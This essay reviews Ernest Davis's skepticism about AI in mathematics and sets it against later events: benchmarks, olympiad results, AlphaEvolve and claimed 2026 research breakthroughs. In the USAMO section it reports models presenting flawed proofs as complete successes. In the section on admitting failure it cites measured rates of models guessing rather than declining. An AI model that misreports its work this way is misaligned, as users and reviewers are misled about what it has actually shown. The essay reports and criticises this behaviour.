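A larger gap is that Davis had tried the problems on no human except himself. In 2025, he guessed that a capable second- or third-year mathematics major with suitable software would get 80–90%, which would put the best model level with such a student, but he noted that he had never taught a mathematics course. A student might well get the satellite problem wrong too. Davis observed that most of the 2025 errors were ones a person might plausibly make, unlike the answer about Vega two years earlier.

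### Simple problems in late 2026

As of May 2026, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, the list on Davis's website, had no mathematics test later than July 2025. On more recent benchmarks by others, the models do much better with words than with pictures.

SimpleBench is a useful measure of everyday reasoning in plain text. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately tricky wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%, but a gap of about two points means little with so few people. The developers once stated on the benchmark's website that people outperformed every model, but they have since crossed that out.

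*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, measured reliability directly with 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

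The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. To get credit for a family of four prompts, a model had to answer each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16 (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families.

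If Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. The actual figure is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families of questions. Astra consistently answers most of these easy questions correctly but fails repeatedly on a few.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning, and 12 test basic arithmetic, so the exam barely tests Davis's kind of word problem. These numbers may be small partly because the selection removed questions that the five models already answered correctly every time.

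Human raters also missed some of the exam's original questions, averaging 90.8% on single attempts, according to Faisal. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models make similar errors on simple everyday reasoning. The people answered each question twice, and those who got it wrong the first time were considerably more likely to get it wrong again, so carelessness cannot explain all their errors. Davis assumes that ordinary people solve elementary problems reliably, which is plausible for the coin problem, but he did not measure it.

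Spatial reasoning was the weakness that persisted through all three of Davis's tests. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes 80 text questions about objects in three-dimensional space, relevant to games and augmented reality. GPT-5.5 scored highest of 16 models, at 93.8%. All 16 failed two questions, one of which asked for the direction to the left of a moving object. The usual mistake was to multiply two vectors in the wrong order, which swaps left and right. That mistake may have more to do with the conventions of 3D software than with picturing a scene. The scoring also penalized answers that left out a required step. Snap ran the benchmark in mid-2026, before the current models came out.

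The same model did far worse with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, and three people averaged 96.1%. A model can solve a word problem like the cylinder problem without seeing a cylinder, so these puzzles matter more for Davis's doubts about whether a machine could follow a proof that relies on a picture.

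### Applied problems

Davis expected AI's lack of common sense to matter in applied mathematics, and a test using a graduate economics exam comes fairly close to checking this. In *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026), the best of 38 models answered 83.4% of the unaltered problems correctly, and the median model 58.1%. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the problems, average accuracy on answers given without an explanation fell from 55.2% to 43.6%.

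That drop fits Davis's expectation, because ignoring what is irrelevant is part of building a mathematical model. But it is an average over all 38 models, the weakest of which got only 27.4% of the unaltered problems right, so the best models may be much harder to distract. The exam is also an indirect test of modeling, because exam problems generally come with their assumptions already chosen. Davis was concerned with the choice itself, such as deciding whether a biologist can treat a population as evenly mixed and noticing when the answer depends on that simplification.

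## Davis on olympiad and research mathematics, and the results since

Davis has also judged AI on much harder mathematics, including olympiad problems and open questions. He expected a lack of common sense to matter little for formal proof, so his doubts here are mainly about the models' confident wrong answers, the companies' secrecy and AI's limited record in research.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

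The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a proof contest for the country's best high school students. Researchers gave the March 2025 problems to six leading models, including o1-pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within hours of the contest, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. Experts graded the proofs, and no model scored above 5%.

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) were less concerned with the scores than with how the models failed. They acknowledged that many professional mathematicians have to work hard on such problems. But human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, while the models claimed success every time and gave proofs with a large gap or an outright error. The AI researcher Lucas Nestler accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof by o3 to show that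 the model could do better, but that proof was also invalid. Davis and Marcus thought this showed the danger of invalid proofs that look plausible, since this one had fooled Nestler.

They took more seriously an objection from the economist Kevin Bryan, who thought that better prompts might help. They replied that anyone who believed this should produce the evidence. In any case, they thought the important challenge was to get models "to say 'I give up' when they can't" solve a problem, rather than to get them to solve more USAMO problems. They had seen no evidence that any prompt helped models to give up when they should.

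### Gold in 2025, full marks in 2026

Scores had risen by July 2025, when experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, on which only six of the 630 human contestants earned full marks. The IMO graded DeepMind's answers, and Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges.

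In their essay on the contest, Davis and Marcus called such a performance "awfully impressive" but dismissed an OpenAI researcher's suggestion that it might come to be seen as AI's moon landing. Twenty-six contestants had scored higher and 45 had the same score, so each system had tied for 27th place in a contest for high school students. They also objected that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier models. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problems.

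Just before publishing, they added a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who had used a multistep protocol and careful prompts to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, an existing model, to solve the same five problems. Two of the solutions needed hints specific to the problem, but the report still supported Bryan's suggestion that prompting could greatly affect how many problems a model solved.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a more technical argument for restraint, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. DeepMind's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May, and its AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest therefore had no problem hard enough to reveal a new ability but easy enough for the systems to have a real chance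 of solving it.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each system could submit only one answer per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps. This matters for Davis and Marcus's argument because their concern in April was unreliable proofs.

The easiest of the five problems, about lines covering a triangle of points, also exposed a weakness that Davis had found in his own tests. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, but both AI systems took paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition.

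At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the human exam, had their models solve them under a time limit without human help, and sent the answers to the IMO for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks, so AI, which had "tied for 27th place" in 2025, now tied for first. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, independently tested four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each.

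### Whether models admit failure

A perfect score doesn't show what a model does when it can't find a solution. There is one secondhand report on this about the 2025 contest, in which an OpenAI researcher said the company's model recognized that it did not have the right answer to the sixth problem. Epoch AI considers this claim plausible.

More recent measurements concern facts instead of proofs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini results show that a strong model can usually decline when it doesn't know the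 answer. But two of the leading companies still sell models that guess at least half the time in such cases, so Davis and Marcus's complaint has held up much better than the USAMO scores.

In mathematics, formal verification offers a way around the problem. Davis and Marcus had pointed out that AlphaProof could fail to find a proof but could not produce an incorrect one, because a formal verifier checked its work. Mathematicians can now ask general models for the same safeguard. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, gives a typical prompt for an open problem, which tells the model to check its results carefully and build a Lean certificate. The prompt also tells the model not to give up. Davis and Marcus had wanted roughly the opposite, for a model to say when it could not solve a problem.

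### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Davis began reviewing AI tools for research mathematics before the olympiad results. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he examined FunSearch, a DeepMind system that had improved on known results for several problems in combinatorics and related fields.

The best known of these is the cap set problem. It concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different, as with 012, 112 and 212. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Strings made only of 0s and 1s always form a cap set, because three digits can't all be different if each is 0 or 1. For n = 8, that gives a cap set of 2⁸, or 256, strings. Mathematicians had found one of 496, and FunSearch found one of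 512.

FunSearch starts with a human-written program that goes through the strings in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. The result depends on the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch gives a language model two functions that have produced large cap sets, has the model write a third like them, scores it, and repeats this millions of times.

Davis called this use of a language model "off-the-charts weird." Nobody tells the model what problem it is working on, so it couldn't use superhuman mathematical ability even if it had it. He was more interested in what the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg did with the output. Ellenberg noticed that one of the functions relied on a symmetry nobody had recognized, and he used that symmetry to narrow the search. FunSearch alone had raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the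 narrower search raised it to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is 2.756.

Davis said nobody could predict FunSearch's impact with certainty, but he considered it "one of the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. He also saw "essentially zero reason" to think it or any related technique would help with society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, improved on the best known solutions to 13 mathematical problems. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis accepted that this answered his question about whether the approach worked beyond a few cases. He was also impressed by AlphaEvolve's practical results at Google, which included a 0.7% gain in the use of data center resources and a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. These are real engineering problems, though not society's most pressing challenges, and "least promising"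 already looked too harsh 17 months after he wrote it.

Davis still doubted that the new mathematical results were important. AlphaEvolve could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than a well-known shortcut called Strassen's method, but some of the 48 involved complex numbers. Because one complex multiplication takes three real ones, he calculated that AlphaEvolve's method needed between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers, more than the 49 in Strassen's method.

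His other example was the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres of radius 1 can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the largest known number from 592 to 593, while the proven upper limit is 868. In one of the papers that had established 592, the result took up a single paragraph and was a by-product of a 26-page study of symmetry. Davis, who stressed that he was no expert, guessed that such a study was more likely to lead to further results than an isolated record.

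Davis said that only specialists could judge how exciting the new results were. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who had suggested problems for AlphaEvolve, later called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks." Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), which quotes Tao, described some of the new AI results as comparable to published research but none as a world-beating breakthrough. That verdict covers AI tools in general, not just AlphaEvolve, but it fits Davis's assessment fairly well.

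### Schmidt's forecast

In their July 2025 essay, Davis and Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They did not say where Schmidt had made it, but the wording matches an episode of the podcast Moonshots (2025), in which he said we would likely see "worldclass mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based." *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025) dates the episode to July 17, so the year he gave ended on July 17, 2026.

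Schmidt's reason was that mathematics has a more limited language than ordinary speech and needs no data from the physical world, so AI can keep practicing for as long as there is electricity. This is close to Davis's own comparison of formal proof to chess. But Schmidt was not consistent about the date. In April 2025 he said the industry expected AI to match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025). In December, The Harvard Crimson (2025) quoted him saying "many people believe" AI mathematicians would arrive in the next year, which would extend the deadline to the end of 2026.

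Davis and Marcus based their dismissal on AI's record. In their view, the only theorem of even middling importance that AI had proved on its own was the Robbins conjecture in algebra, in 1996.

### What AI achieved within the year

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI on research more directly by publishing *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions that had come up in their own work. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight of them, while publicly available models managed three. OpenAI's models had feedback from human mathematicians, which the rules did not allow. Around the same time, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or middling IMO problems.

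The first major result came in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years ago. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the counterexample a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

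The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, noted that most people who worked on the problem had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. The model persistently applied known techniques to try to disprove it. Bloom's comments appear in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, which Marcus wrote without Davis. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" but pointed out that outsiders had "a numerator but not a denominator" because they did not know how many prompts OpenAI had tried or how many had failed.

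*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes a second round of First Proof, which followed in June with ten new problems and referee reports on the AI solutions. The organizers accepted a proof if a journal would have asked only for minor revisions. According to Scientific American, the models were especially good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar methods in new settings. One model succeeded with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered too tedious to pursue.

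By July 17, AI had one famous result and a growing number of solid smaller ones. A world-class mathematician normally has a body of important work, so on a strict reading Schmidt's forecast narrowly failed.

### What came soon after

| Date in 2026 | Result | Days after July 17 |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | 2 |
| July 23 | Disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about 30 years old | 6 |
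| July 30 | Disproof of the Maxwell conjecture, 153 years old | 13 |
| August 1 | Ten OpenAI results on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade | 15 |
| September 8 | Announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | 53 |
| October 6 | OpenAI manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems | 81 |
| November 23 | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | 129 |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About four months |

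The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if such a function meets a simple condition, another set of polynomials can always reverse it. Claude Fable found a counterexample two days after Schmidt's year ended. Fortune (2026) places the result in a rapid series that began with the 2025 olympiad, and The Algorithmic Bridge lists the two disproofs that followed later that month.

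Schneier (2026) argued in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians," but called its results stunning. By then, Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof, also produced with AI, came three months later.

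Navier–Stokes, a problem about the equations of fluid flow, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Emory News' *A human problem* (2026) discusses the future of mathematics after OpenAI announced that it had solved a Millennium problem. There was a dispute about the Navier–Stokes solution, but Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, considers the announcement a turning point that made AI's power in mathematics undeniable. Goldberg had not predicted this and did not believe it until the end of July, about two weeks after Schmidt's deadline.

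VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. These formulas differ only in a sign, but there are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, while the new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the matrix's size. Scott Aaronson, who had tested GPT-4 with Davis in 2023, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released its proof first and OpenAI followed, both with versions for Lean.

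The October release also provided something close to the denominator Marcus had wanted, the number of problems attempted. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI's ten August results had come without one. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of problems given to the model in the October project at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, which is an extraordinary rate for research problems, though it would be a low score on an exam. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error.

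Schmidt's date was slightly too early, but calling his prediction "pure fantasy" was a worse misjudgment. Davis and Marcus were right that a high score in a student contest did not guarantee success in research. But they were wrong to treat AI's poor record since 1996 as strong evidence about the next twelve months, because the systems that had just won gold were very different from the ones behind that record.

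### Solving problems and understanding them

The results have not persuaded mathematicians that AI is doing what they value most. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In November, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) described shock waves through the discipline.

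Davis had used a similar standard when he preferred the study of symmetry to AlphaEvolve's extra sphere. The standard is reasonable for judging how much a result matters, but it doesn't justify the "pure fantasy" remark, which was about what AI would be able to do. It also doesn't make the 2026 results minor, since the medalists themselves called the problems major.

Davis does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these results. As of February 2026, the newest entry in Davis's *Writings for a general audience* was the IMO essay of July 2025. Marcus has kept writing about AI and mathematics, but his recent articles don't show what Davis now thinks.
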